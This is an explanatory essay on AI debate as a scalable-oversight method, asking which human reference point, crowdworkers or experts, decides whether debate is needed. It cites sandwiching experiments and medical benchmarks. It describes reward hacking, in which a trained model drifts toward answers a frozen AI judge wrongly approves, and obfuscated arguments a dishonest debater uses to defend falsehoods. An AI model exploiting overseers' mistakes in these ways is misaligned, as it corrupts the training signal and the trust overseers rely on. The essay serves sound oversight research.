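# Crowdworkers or domain experts: which human reference point decides whether AI debate is needed for oversight

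## How human judgements train models, and what debate adds

Debate is a method for training AI models in which two AI players argue against each other before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. It is meant to fix the usual way of training models on human judgements, which this section describes first.

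Developers build a language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text, so it can continue almost any passage, good or bad. Developers then adjust it to give useful, correct answers. They need some signal of which answers are better to do this.

### From a rater's click to a reward

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot what to take for a sore knee. The model writes two answers. One recommends ibuprofen with food, in three friendly paragraphs. The other advises the patient, in two lines, to avoid ibuprofen because taking it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, and to ask a pharmacist about paracetamol. A rater picks the answer they think is better. The rater might be a crowdworker, who is paid by the task or the hour to compare outputs and has no professional training in the subject, or a domain expert, here a doctor or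 a pharmacist.

Developers collect many thousands of raters' choices between pairs of answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The usual rule for fitting it sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 88%. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

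The reward depends on which answer raters chose, and no step checks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. If raters chose a friendly three-paragraph answer that recommended ibuprofen, the model learns both to be friendly and to recommend ibuprofen.

The reward can also come from another language model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge reads the answer and its verdict is the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had the judge vote eight times on each answer and averaged the votes, so six votes in favour gave a reward of 0.75. They think developers will naturally use the previous generation of model to judge the next one. An AI judge is cheap and works on any kind of task, but it makes mistakes just as a rater does. A model can learn to earn reward from those mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

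Neither kind of judge is needed when somebody already knows the answer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This works well for competition mathematics, though a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. There is no answer key for a summary of a very long document, open-ended research or a trade-off between values, the cases Kenton and colleagues have in mind for debate. The knee question falls in between. A judge can look up the drug interaction in a reference book, but deciding whether the whole reply is good advice for this patient takes judgement.

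### When the overseer cannot tell

The overseer here is whoever supplies that judgement, whether a crowdworker, an expert, a user or another model. Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by what the overseer can manage. People can do some tasks themselves, and a model can learn these by imitation. Other tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, are ones people cannot do but can recognise when done, and RLHF works for these. For harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether even a finished answer is right, because it is too hard to follow or has a flaw too subtle to spot.

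Better models make this last group larger. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike pointed out that models keep getting better at harder tasks while the difficulty of what people can reliably evaluate stays the same. He expects RLHF to start failing when models' tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably. Scalable oversight covers methods, including debate, that are meant to let overseers judge work they could not judge unaided. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind also call it amplified oversight, since the help comes from AI.

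### The debate game

In the 2018 version, both players see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks the player who gave the most useful true information, and the other player loses. The players choose their own answers, and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

More recent training runs tend to give the players different jobs. With the knee question, a round in the style of Kenton and colleagues would go like this:

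1. Alice writes a proposal, which is to take ibuprofen with food.
2. Bob reads the question and the proposal and writes a critique. Ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, he says, and the leaflet in the warfarin box warns about it.
3. In some versions Alice then gets a rebuttal. She might reply that food protects the stomach.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides whether Alice's answer is correct.
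5. If a share r of the judge's votes goes to Alice, her reward is r and Bob's is 1 − r.

Alice and Bob are one model given two prompts, so the model trains against itself, much as game-playing programs learn chess or Go. The judge stays fixed during training. It may be a person, but people's time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested saving it the way RLHF does. People would judge some of the debates, and a reward model fitted to their verdicts would judge the rest.

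Look at what the judge had to do in the example. Without Bob, a crowdworker needs to know about drug interactions, or at least to suspect one. With Bob, it is enough to read a leaflet. (Alice's rebuttal doesn't help her much, since Bob's point was about bleeding in general and warfarin acts on the whole body.)

### Why a weak judge might be enough

The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a player's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, because an equally strong opponent will find any lie and point it out.

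"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't compare every destination on every ground. The full case for Bali is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single branch. That branch is evidence about the rest of the tree because each debater has a strong incentive to steer towards the other's weakest point. The debate ends at a statement that the judge can settle and that neither debater expects to overturn.

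A harder example is a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof is wrong and that its first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They dispute that step, then a step within it, and so on until only one small inference remains. That inference may still contain terms the judge doesn't know. But if both players agree that objects of a certain kind are always unique, and that the object in question is of that kind, a judge who knows basic mathematics can see that the object is unique without knowing what it is. Alice can't switch to attacking another lemma, because she committed at the start to where the first error was.

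Irving and colleagues made the hope more precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. In the analogy, the judge is an algorithm H whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If a player can give H a supporting statement x to check, H can answer questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts". These questions make up the class NP, which corresponds roughly to RLHF. If an opponent can then give a reply y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". If the number of turns can grow polynomially, debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

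Counting primes shows how a judge can settle a large question with little checking. Alice states how many primes there are below 2^30 (about a billion) and how many are in the lower half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after 30 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract some counts and test whether that number is prime.

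A person is not H, and the 2018 paper calls these results only analogies. Its one experiment used a small image classifier to judge handwritten digits. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest player chose the pixels, though in the debate it had to decide between only two digits instead of ten. The paper lists many worries about human judges. They may believe what they want to hear or lose track of a hundred-statement argument, and some reasoning may depend on concepts that nobody can break into checkable steps.

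Later work identified two problems with the theory. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, noted that the original framework assumed an honest player who could simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest player who uses exponentially many. Beth Barnes and Christiano had meanwhile found a problem they called obfuscated arguments, in which a lie is harder to refute than to tell. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes it, the player on the wrong side produces a long, complicated chain of argument to which the player on the right side has no simple, concise rebuttal.

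The 2018 paper interprets the theory as implying a threshold of judging ability above which, in practice, only the strength of the players limits debate. It leaves open whether humans are above that threshold. It also notes that some people judge better than others, so one could give better judges more weight, take a majority vote or train judges for the work. Even at the outset, then, "the human judge" could mean quite different people.

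### Training with debate, and holding a debate once

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models. They say that once training is over, the model can stop after the players have stated their answers, without any argument. People also study a different use of debate, in which a user asks a question, watches two chatbots argue and makes up their own mind, and this may be worthwhile too.

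Barnes said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that if you held a single debate between two copies of a model, you would have no particular reason to believe the answer. Debate is meant to help by providing a training signal. A model that has played the game many times, and lost whenever its opponent exposed a falsehood, should have learned to give answers that survive an opponent's challenges.

The two uses also have different measures of success. A single debate succeeds if it makes the judge more likely to reach the right verdict, while training succeeds if the model's own answers improve. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, said that research had so far basically shown more accurate supervisors, whereas the field wants more accurate models. A gain for the judge is some reason to expect a gain for the model, but training puts the judge under pressure that a single debate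 does not, because the debaters keep searching for whatever wins.

### Consultancy

A judge may do better after a debate because a second AI argued against the first, or only because the judge heard an explanation. To separate these effects, researchers compare debate with consultancy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) define consultancy as a single AI trying to convince a judge, who can ask it questions. They also compare both methods with a judge who answers alone.

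In some experiments the researchers tell the consultant which answer to defend. In open consultancy the model defends the answer it chose itself, which is closer to what an ordinary chatbot does. Plain RLAIF is closer still, because it is roughly open consultancy without the judge's questions. If the model recommends ibuprofen, for example, the judge reads only the model's own argument for it.

### The dispute

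In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate needed more training steps than its one-sided alternatives to reach its best accuracy, and it made the software more complicated. A developer therefore wants a reason to use it. A common argument against doing so is that no task in current training is superhuman, so people can still judge the work directly and debate is unnecessary for now.

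Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has made a similar point about oversight in general. Wiblin interviewed him on 4 December 2025, before any of the 2026 models (transcript in the forum post *rohin shah on agi safety*). Shah said he had first worried about models becoming superhuman and making arguments that people struggle to follow, but that this is "basically not true of current AI systems". He also co-wrote the 2026 debate paper, so he is unlikely to have meant the remark as a case against working on debate.

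Sources differ on which humans a model must surpass to count as superhuman. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a future in which even human experts cannot reliably verify what models produce. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, write of systems that match or exceed "human capabilities" without specifying which humans. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes concern about models with more expertise than most human users, a much lower threshold than surpassing experts. Irving told the magazine that debaters have to be better than the judge, and that what "better" means will depend on the task.

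Whether a model is superhuman also depends on the judge. A model might answer questions about drug interactions better than any crowdworker but worse than the best clinical pharmacologists. It would then be superhuman when measured against the crowdworkers, but not against the pharmacologists.

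## Four reference points, and the difference between doing a task and judging it

Someone who calls a model superhuman at advising patients on warfarin might be comparing it with any of four parties.

| Reference point | Who this is for the warfarin question | Time and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | A person paid by the hour to compare answers, with no training in medicine or pharmacy | A few minutes, perhaps a web search |
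| Ordinary practitioner | A high-street pharmacist or a family doctor | Whatever the working day allows, with the usual reference books |
| Best available expert | A clinical pharmacologist who specialises in blood thinners, or a panel of them | As long as they need, with the research literature, the patient's records and each other |
| Overseer actually used | Whoever supplies the verdict that training rewards | Whatever the developer provides |

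The ordinary practitioner and the best available expert are both domain experts, so it is easy to switch from one to the other in the middle of an argument, but their abilities may differ greatly. A pharmacist at a counter has a couple of minutes for each patient while others wait, whereas a panel of experts can read the trials, request the patient's blood results and discuss the case until someone notices what the others missed.

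The overseer actually used is defined by its role rather than by a level of skill. In the 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the overseer was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller and weaker model than the one being trained.

### One model, two verdicts

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions, mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) compared people and a model on it. The model, an Anthropic chat assistant that later models have far surpassed, answered 65.6% of the questions correctly at its best setting. Crowdworkers from the data-labelling company Surge AI averaged 57.2% without using the web. MMLU's creators estimated that a committee of experts would score about 90%, but no such committee took the test.

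On the same questions, this model scored about 8 points higher than a crowdworker, which makes it superhuman by that standard, but about 24 points lower than a panel of experts.

Even the crowdworker reference point depends on who is included and whether their answers are pooled. When Bowman and colleagues pooled the answers of four crowdworkers, giving more weight to the confident ones, the group scored 66.0% and the model no longer had a lead. They had also hired a fifth person, who scored 84% alone, but left this person out of the results because the experiment needed people who knew less than the model. Anyone who claims that a model beats crowdworkers should therefore state how many it beat, how the researchers chose them, and what time and tools they had.

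### The performance gap and the oversight gap

These figures all measure how well someone does a task, but training depends on how well someone judges the model's attempt at it.

For a set of tasks whose correct answers are known, let m be the share the model gets right and h the share the reference point gets right. The performance gap is m − h. In the MMLU example, it is 65.6 − 57.2 = 8.4 points against a crowdworker and 65.6 − 90 = −24.4 points against the panel.

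Now the overseer judges which of the model's outputs are right. Let j be the share of outputs the overseer labels correctly, by approving right ones and rejecting wrong ones. The oversight gap is 1 − j. It is zero for an overseer who always judges correctly, regardless of how they would have scored on the tasks themselves.

Both h and j can describe the same person, which is one reason people confuse them. A researcher measures h by giving the person only the question, and j by giving them the question and the model's answer.

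There is a trap in j. If the model is right 80% of the time, an overseer who approves everything without reading it labels 80% of the outputs correctly. It helps to split j into two parts. Let s be the share of right outputs that the overseer approves, and c the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches. Then

j = m × s + (1 − m) × c.

Suppose the model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and the overseer approves 95% of the right answers and rejects 30% of the wrong ones. The overseer then makes 76 correct approvals and 6 correct rejections, so j is 82% and the oversight gap is 18 points. Even though the gap may look tolerable, the overseer has approved and rewarded 14 of the 20 wrong answers.

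Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring their judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four counts (right answers approved and rejected, wrong answers approved and rejected). It is 1 for perfect verdicts and around 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. The overseer in the invented example gets 0.33, which looks much worse than 82%.

They also measured how well the judge solved the problems itself. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, and the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems (those held back from training). The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Under plain RLAIF, without a critic, the judge's verdicts then got steadily worse, even though the judge was frozen and its ability to solve problems cannot have changed. The verdicts got worse because training had shifted the model toward answers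 that the judge wrongly approved.

This makes j specific to an overseer and a model at a particular stage of training, so testing the overseer on last month's outputs doesn't measure the gap on this month's.

### Hard to do and easy to check, or the other way round

The performance gap and the oversight gap do not always move together, so it is useful to name them separately. Examples of either one changing without the other are easy to find.

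A school timetable might have 900 lessons, 40 teachers and a long list of rules about rooms and part-time staff. Building one by hand takes weeks, and the best human timetabler may never find one that satisfies every rule. A computer program can do it in minutes. The program is superhuman by any reference point, but an office assistant can check the result by going through the rules one at a time. The oversight gap is close to zero, so a debate about the timetable is unnecessary.

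(This works only for one kind of output. If the program reports that no timetable can satisfy all the rules, the assistant has nothing to go through. Checking that claim may be as hard as the original search.)

The opposite case is long work that an expert could do but has no time to review. Suppose a company wants to buy another and needs a report on the target's 2,000 contracts. A senior lawyer could read them all and write the report in six weeks, and hers might well be better than a model's. The model writes its report in an afternoon, and she has one day to approve it, in which she can read perhaps a hundred contracts. If the model overlooked a clause in contract 1,412 that cancels the agreement on a change of ownership, she will probably approve a report with a serious omission. The model has no performance advantage over her, but the oversight gap is large. Debate might close this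 sort of gap, since an opposing debater that has read every contract can direct her to contract 1,412.

Bowman and colleagues measured something close to this with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Any fluent English reader with a college education should be able to answer them after reading the story, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes. Bowman and colleagues allowed five. Their crowdworkers scored 48.6%, whereas the best published result for a team of readers without that limit is 93.5%. Nearly all of the difference must come from time, as the questions need no special knowledge. The low figure is still an h and not a j, because the crowdworkers were answering questions and not grading a model's answers. But an overseer who cannot find the answer in five minutes will often be unable to confirm somebody else's in five minutes either.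 (Again there was an exception whom the researchers left out, a very fast reader who scored 89%.)

Between these extremes, judging a task can require doing it. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to decide whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct, regardless of the reasoning. Even if the judge finds a mistake in the reasoning, the answer might still be right, by luck or because the mistake didn't affect it. The judge can then no longer rely on the model's working and may have to solve the problem from scratch. They point out that this is much harder than finding one faulty step, and that it removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

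The argument that debate can wait is that no current task is superhuman, so people can still judge the work. The premise is about the performance gap, but the conclusion is about the oversight gap. The conclusion follows only if whoever could do the task can also judge it with the time and tools they will have. That assumption is reasonable for a two-line answer about ibuprofen but false for the lawyer with one day.

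### Sandwiching

To find out whether debate narrows an oversight gap, researchers need to know which verdicts were correct, and nobody knows this for the tasks where debate would matter most. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less skilled group tries to get good work out of the model, and the more skilled group checks the results.

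Bowman and colleagues, who turned the proposal into an experimental design, borrow Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal of outdated research and amateur opinion. The experiment tests whether people with no medical training can get the model to give only sound advice. They can question it, train it, compare its answers or set up debates, but they can't consult a clinician or open a medical textbook. They stop when they are convinced that the model's advice is reliable, and clinicians review it only after that.

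If the clinicians find bad advice, the researchers revise the method and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, across many subjects, without correction from experts, because nobody will be able to provide that correction once models are better than the experts.

Bowman and colleagues explain that debate fits this design well because it can pressure a player to make the best possible case for a wrong answer. The less skilled group must then cope with capable deception even if the model is normally well behaved, which makes the test harder and closer to the situation that worries people.

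Their own experiment tested the simplest form of help, a chat with the model, rather than debate. It also relaxed the design by letting the crowdworkers talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using published answer keys in place of the experts. The results cover four crowdworkers on each task, who answered 100 questions alone and another 100 with the model's help.

| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
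|---|---|---|
| One crowdworker alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best setting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One crowdworker with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four crowdworkers with the model, pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (MMLU, estimated) or readers without the limit (QuALITY) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The crowdworkers with the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone, and improved on their own unaided scores by more than that. They could not have beaten the model by simply copying its answers.

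They described their methods in their notes. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model on facts and definitions and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each of the four options as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between, so that the model could not make its answers consistent with earlier ones. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation from the text and then looked it up. They were paid at least $20 an hour and devised these ways of questioning a single model as they worked.

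Some features of the experiment made the task easier than real oversight would be. The crowdworkers saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Their scores rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second half, so this may not have mattered much. Leaving out the two strongest people also removed the cases where the model's help was least likely to add anything.

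The confidence figures are more worrying. With the model's help, the crowdworkers' average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. On 84 of the 100 questions, their pooled answer reached the scale's maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept false claims because the model made them sound plausible, and they say the method is not good enough for high-stakes use. It would also be a poor source of reward, because it encourages reward hacking.

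### When the model passes the experts

Sandwiching works only while the model's ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, looked ideal for this kind of research. It is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, people with PhDs in the subject get 65% right, while skilled people from outside it get only 34% even with web access. Guessing among the four options gives 25%. A model that scored 50% would have been about midway between the two groups.

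Current models score far above the middle. In the table that accompanies OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 94.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 93.7%. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a page that collects scores from elsewhere, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 96.4%.

These scores seem sound, although developers have an interest in reporting high ones. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20%, slightly above the figure in OpenAI's table. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own test results for models from 2023 to 2025 and found that most agreed closely.

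The human figures are the less reliable side of the comparison. Artificial Analysis reports them for the Diamond questions, but LLM Reference gives a similar upper limit for experts, below 67%, for GPQA as a whole. The figures may therefore come from the larger set, and experts might score higher or lower on Diamond alone. A lead of about 30 points would remain after a fair-sized correction.

An expert who sees a GPQA question for the first time can no longer serve as the top slice of the sandwich, because that expert is wrong far more often than the model. The answer key still can, because the people who wrote the questions also wrote the key and had time to work out each answer. The key is closer to the best available expert than to the ordinary practitioner. But there is very little left to measure, because the model's score of 96% on 198 questions leaves about eight wrong answers, and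 some of those may be errors in the key. Non-experts who believed everything the model told them would go from 34% to 96% without overseeing anything.

Researchers can check debate against expert labels only while the model is better at the task than the crowdworkers and worse than the experts. Crowdworkers can learn little from the arguments of a model that is worse than they are, and once the model is better than the experts, their labels are wrong more often than its answers.

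Researchers can prolong the useful period by using a weaker model or by handicapping the people, as Bowman and colleagues did with a five-minute limit. They can also replace the experts with something more reliable. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems with known final answers, so their check on the judge didn't depend on anybody's skill, but this isn't possible for the contracts report.

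### How much of the gap a method recovers

Sandwiching experiments often report a single number, the gap recovered. This is the share of the distance between a weak baseline and a trusted ceiling that the method covers:

gap recovered = (method − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline).

In an invented example, crowdworkers read a model's answers and judge whether each one is right. Their verdicts are correct 55% of the time when they work alone and 76% of the time after they watch a debate about each answer. Experts are correct 90% of the time. The gap recovered is (76 − 55) ÷ (90 − 55) = 21 ÷ 35, or 60%.

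That result could still be worse than trusting the model without any debate. If the model's answers are right 80% of the time, somebody who approved all of them unread would also be right 80% of the time and would recover 25 ÷ 35, or 71%, of the gap, which is more than the debates recovered. Any report of the gap recovered should therefore include the model's own accuracy, so that readers can tell whether the overseers added anything.

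For a user who only wants an answer, this is reason enough to trust the model. But approving every answer is useless for training, because every answer then earns the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. Suppose the crowdworkers reach their 76% by approving 80% of the right answers and catching 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, that makes 64 correct approvals and 12 correct rejections. They make more mistakes than the person who approves everything, but that person catches none of the 20 wrong answers. The crowdworkers' verdicts reward right answers more often than wrong ones, so a model can learn from them, at least until it learns which errors they miss.

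In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, crowdworkers with the model recovered more of the gap than the model alone. Based on the figures in the table, they recovered 55% on MMLU, compared with 26% for the model alone, and 63% on QuALITY, compared with 41%. The MMLU result depends on the estimated ceiling of 90%. If a real committee of experts had scored 85%, the same crowdworkers would have recovered 65%.

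A percentage of a gap also doesn't show how wide the gap was. Kenton and colleagues report 45% for debate training, which is only about two percentage points of accuracy because their baseline and ceiling were less than five points apart. By comparison, 60% of the gap in the invented example was 21 points.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

The formula treats the ceiling as the truth. Usually it is a set of expert labels, and experts make mistakes.

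Suppose the experts' labels are right 90% of the time, and a new method is always correct. The method agrees with the experts on the 90% of cases they labelled correctly and disagrees on the other 10%, so a researcher who has only the labels to go by gives it a score of 90%. A method that copied the experts, mistakes included, would score 100%.

A slightly more general version shows how quickly the labels lose their use. Let e be the share of expert labels that are right and p the share of the method's verdicts that are right. Assume that there are only two possible verdicts and that the two parties make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the method's score against the labels is

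p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e).

If e is 90%, a method exactly as good as the experts scores only 82%. It matters more who is wrong when the method and the experts disagree.

| Method's true accuracy | Score against the expert labels | Share of disagreements in which the experts are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 98% | 88.4% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

When the method is much less accurate than the experts, a disagreement usually means the method is wrong, and a researcher can learn from it. When they are equally accurate, either is equally likely to be wrong. When the method is more accurate, most of the errors the researcher attributes to it are the experts' errors. Measured gains are also smaller than real ones. A method that improves from 98% to 100% accuracy eliminates all its mistakes, but its score rises by only 1.6 points.

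The usual remedy is to send the disagreements to a stronger panel with more time. This replaces the ordinary practitioner with the best available expert, and it does find errors, even in answer keys written by experts. It works as long as the panel is better than the model. However, the panel never sees the cases in which the first experts and the model made the same mistake, because those cases produce no disagreement. There may be many of them if both learned from the same outdated textbook, since the assumption of independent errors then fails.

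## Medicine and law: models against laypeople, practitioners and specialists

Researchers who compare models with doctors and lawyers usually have other doctors and lawyers grade both sides, so their results depend on graders who also make mistakes. Their human baselines also vary widely. Some test members of the public, many test a few hospital doctors, and a small number give specialists time to think.

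### Diagnosis from a written record

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1 models on six kinds of clinical reasoning and claimed superhuman performance in all of them. Their most realistic experiment used 79 cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The o1 model and two attending physicians (fully qualified hospital doctors) each listed likely diagnoses at three stages of each visit. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without being told who had written them, and when asked to guess who wrote each one, they answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time.

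| Share of cases with an exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First examination by an emergency physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead over the better physician was nine patients at triage and three at admission. *Science* published a revised version in April 2026. A summary by the medical reference service epocrates gives similar triage figures, with 67.1% for the model and 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians on 76 cases. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world."

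Two doctors are a very small sample, though, and the result is weak evidence of how a panel of specialists would have done.

The results of the other experiments were more mixed than the word "superhuman" suggests. On five written cases about managing patients, o1-preview had a median score of 86%. Physicians in an earlier study of the same cases had scored 34% with their usual references and 41% with GPT-4. On 20 teaching cases, the model got full marks for its written reasoning 78 times out of 80, compared with 28 for attending physicians and 16 for trainee doctors (residents). But on those cases it did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. On six further diagnostic cases, it led physicians by an estimated 20 points, but the confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9, so it may have had no real lead. It estimated probabilities about as well as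 GPT-4.

Developers have replaced o1 and o1-preview several times since 2024, so these results probably understate what a current model could do with the same records.

Unlike an overseer, the graders also had a known answer to compare each list with, since the top score on their scale means that the list contains the target diagnosis. The experiment therefore measures how well the model and the doctors diagnosed patients, not how well a doctor could have judged the model's list before the diagnosis was known.

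Some studies report the seniority of the doctors they tested, which helps to separate the reference points. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis of emergency internal medicine diseases*, a study at a hospital in Zhejiang, used 154 real cases from early 2025. Fifteen junior emergency physicians got the main diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and 86.0% for GPT-4o, both of which newer models have since overtaken.

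A study of prenatal diagnosis, *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, compared three models with an attending physician and a more senior chief physician. The attending physician answered 80% of the questions correctly, fewer than any of the models. The chief physician did better than the models on questions that required clinical reasoning. The study tested only one physician of each rank, so the difference between them could reflect the individuals rather than their seniority. Still, a comparison with only the attending physician would have favored the models.

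Seniority doesn't always make a difference. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists' Support*, which used 50 questions about breast cancer care, attending physicians and residents both averaged 2.64 and GPT-4o averaged 2.92. Some tests are also too easy to show who is better. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* reports 92% for the physicians and 97% to 99% for three older ChatGPT models, but does not treat the difference as clear evidence that the models were better.

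### When a member of the public supplies the facts

In nearly all these tests, the model receives a case that someone has already organized as a doctor would. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that this skips a large part of the work. Benchmark cases usually begin after the history has been taken. Yet in a classic study of 80 new outpatients, which the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one for 66 patients.

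Bean and colleagues tested LLMs for medical consultation in a study with 1,298 members of the public. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, the models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers tested them alone, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%.

The models did far better at the task on their own than people did with their help. The crowdworkers in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues did benefit from chatting with a model, but they had a fixed question with four options and got feedback after each attempt. Someone with a headache has to decide which facts to mention, and nobody tells them afterwards whether they left out the important one.

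Diagnosis is also only part of the job. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for advice on where and how soon to seek care, cites a 2026 test of OpenAI's consumer product ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that it recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their experiment, since emergency doctors often have to decide where a patient should go and what to do immediately, before anyone knows the diagnosis.

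### Whether doctors can improve on the model's answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests written advice. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI and 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote 5,000 realistic conversations, with rubrics listing the criteria a good reply should meet. GPT-4.1 checks each reply against the criteria that apply to it, out of about 48,000 in total.

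OpenAI had doctors write their own replies and edit replies from its models. With models from September 2024, the edited replies scored higher than the models' originals, and the replies doctors wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors. Model scores had risen from 0.32 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 0.60 for o3.

Editing tells us more about oversight than writing does, because a doctor who improves a reply must have noticed something wrong with it or missing from it. If a doctor cannot raise the score of a new model's reply, the reply might have no faults, the doctor might have missed its faults, or the doctor might have fixed something that the rubric gives no credit for. For example, a busy clinician may well lose points for cutting a list of eleven possible causes down to the two that matter. OpenAI notes that doctors don't normally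 write chat-style replies, so the format may favour the model.

*InclusionMed* (2026), a later medical benchmark, notes that reply length can influence automated grading, and therefore reports a length-adjusted score for HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional. HealthBench Professional consists of 525 conversations, each between a clinician and a model.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a comparison with physicians who had unlimited time and web access.

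| Source of the reply | Score on HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

The time limit can't explain this loss, so this comparison comes closer than most to testing models against the best available expert. The choice of cases doesn't obviously explain it either, since if anything it should have hurt the models more than the doctors. About a third of the cases came from doctors deliberately looking for weaknesses in models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

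But OpenAI wrote the test and ran its own product on it. Its lead also depends heavily on that product, since the same model without the clinical workspace beat the physicians by only 4.4 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was level with them. (All these models now have successors, so the ranking is a snapshot.)

*MedRealMM* (2026), by contrast, found that physicians scored higher than the strongest model on real online medical consultations from China, including images. The physicians answered 200 of the cases with ample time and free access to reference material, and their replies were scored with the same rubrics as all the others. They also scored higher than the doctors who had originally answered the patients online.

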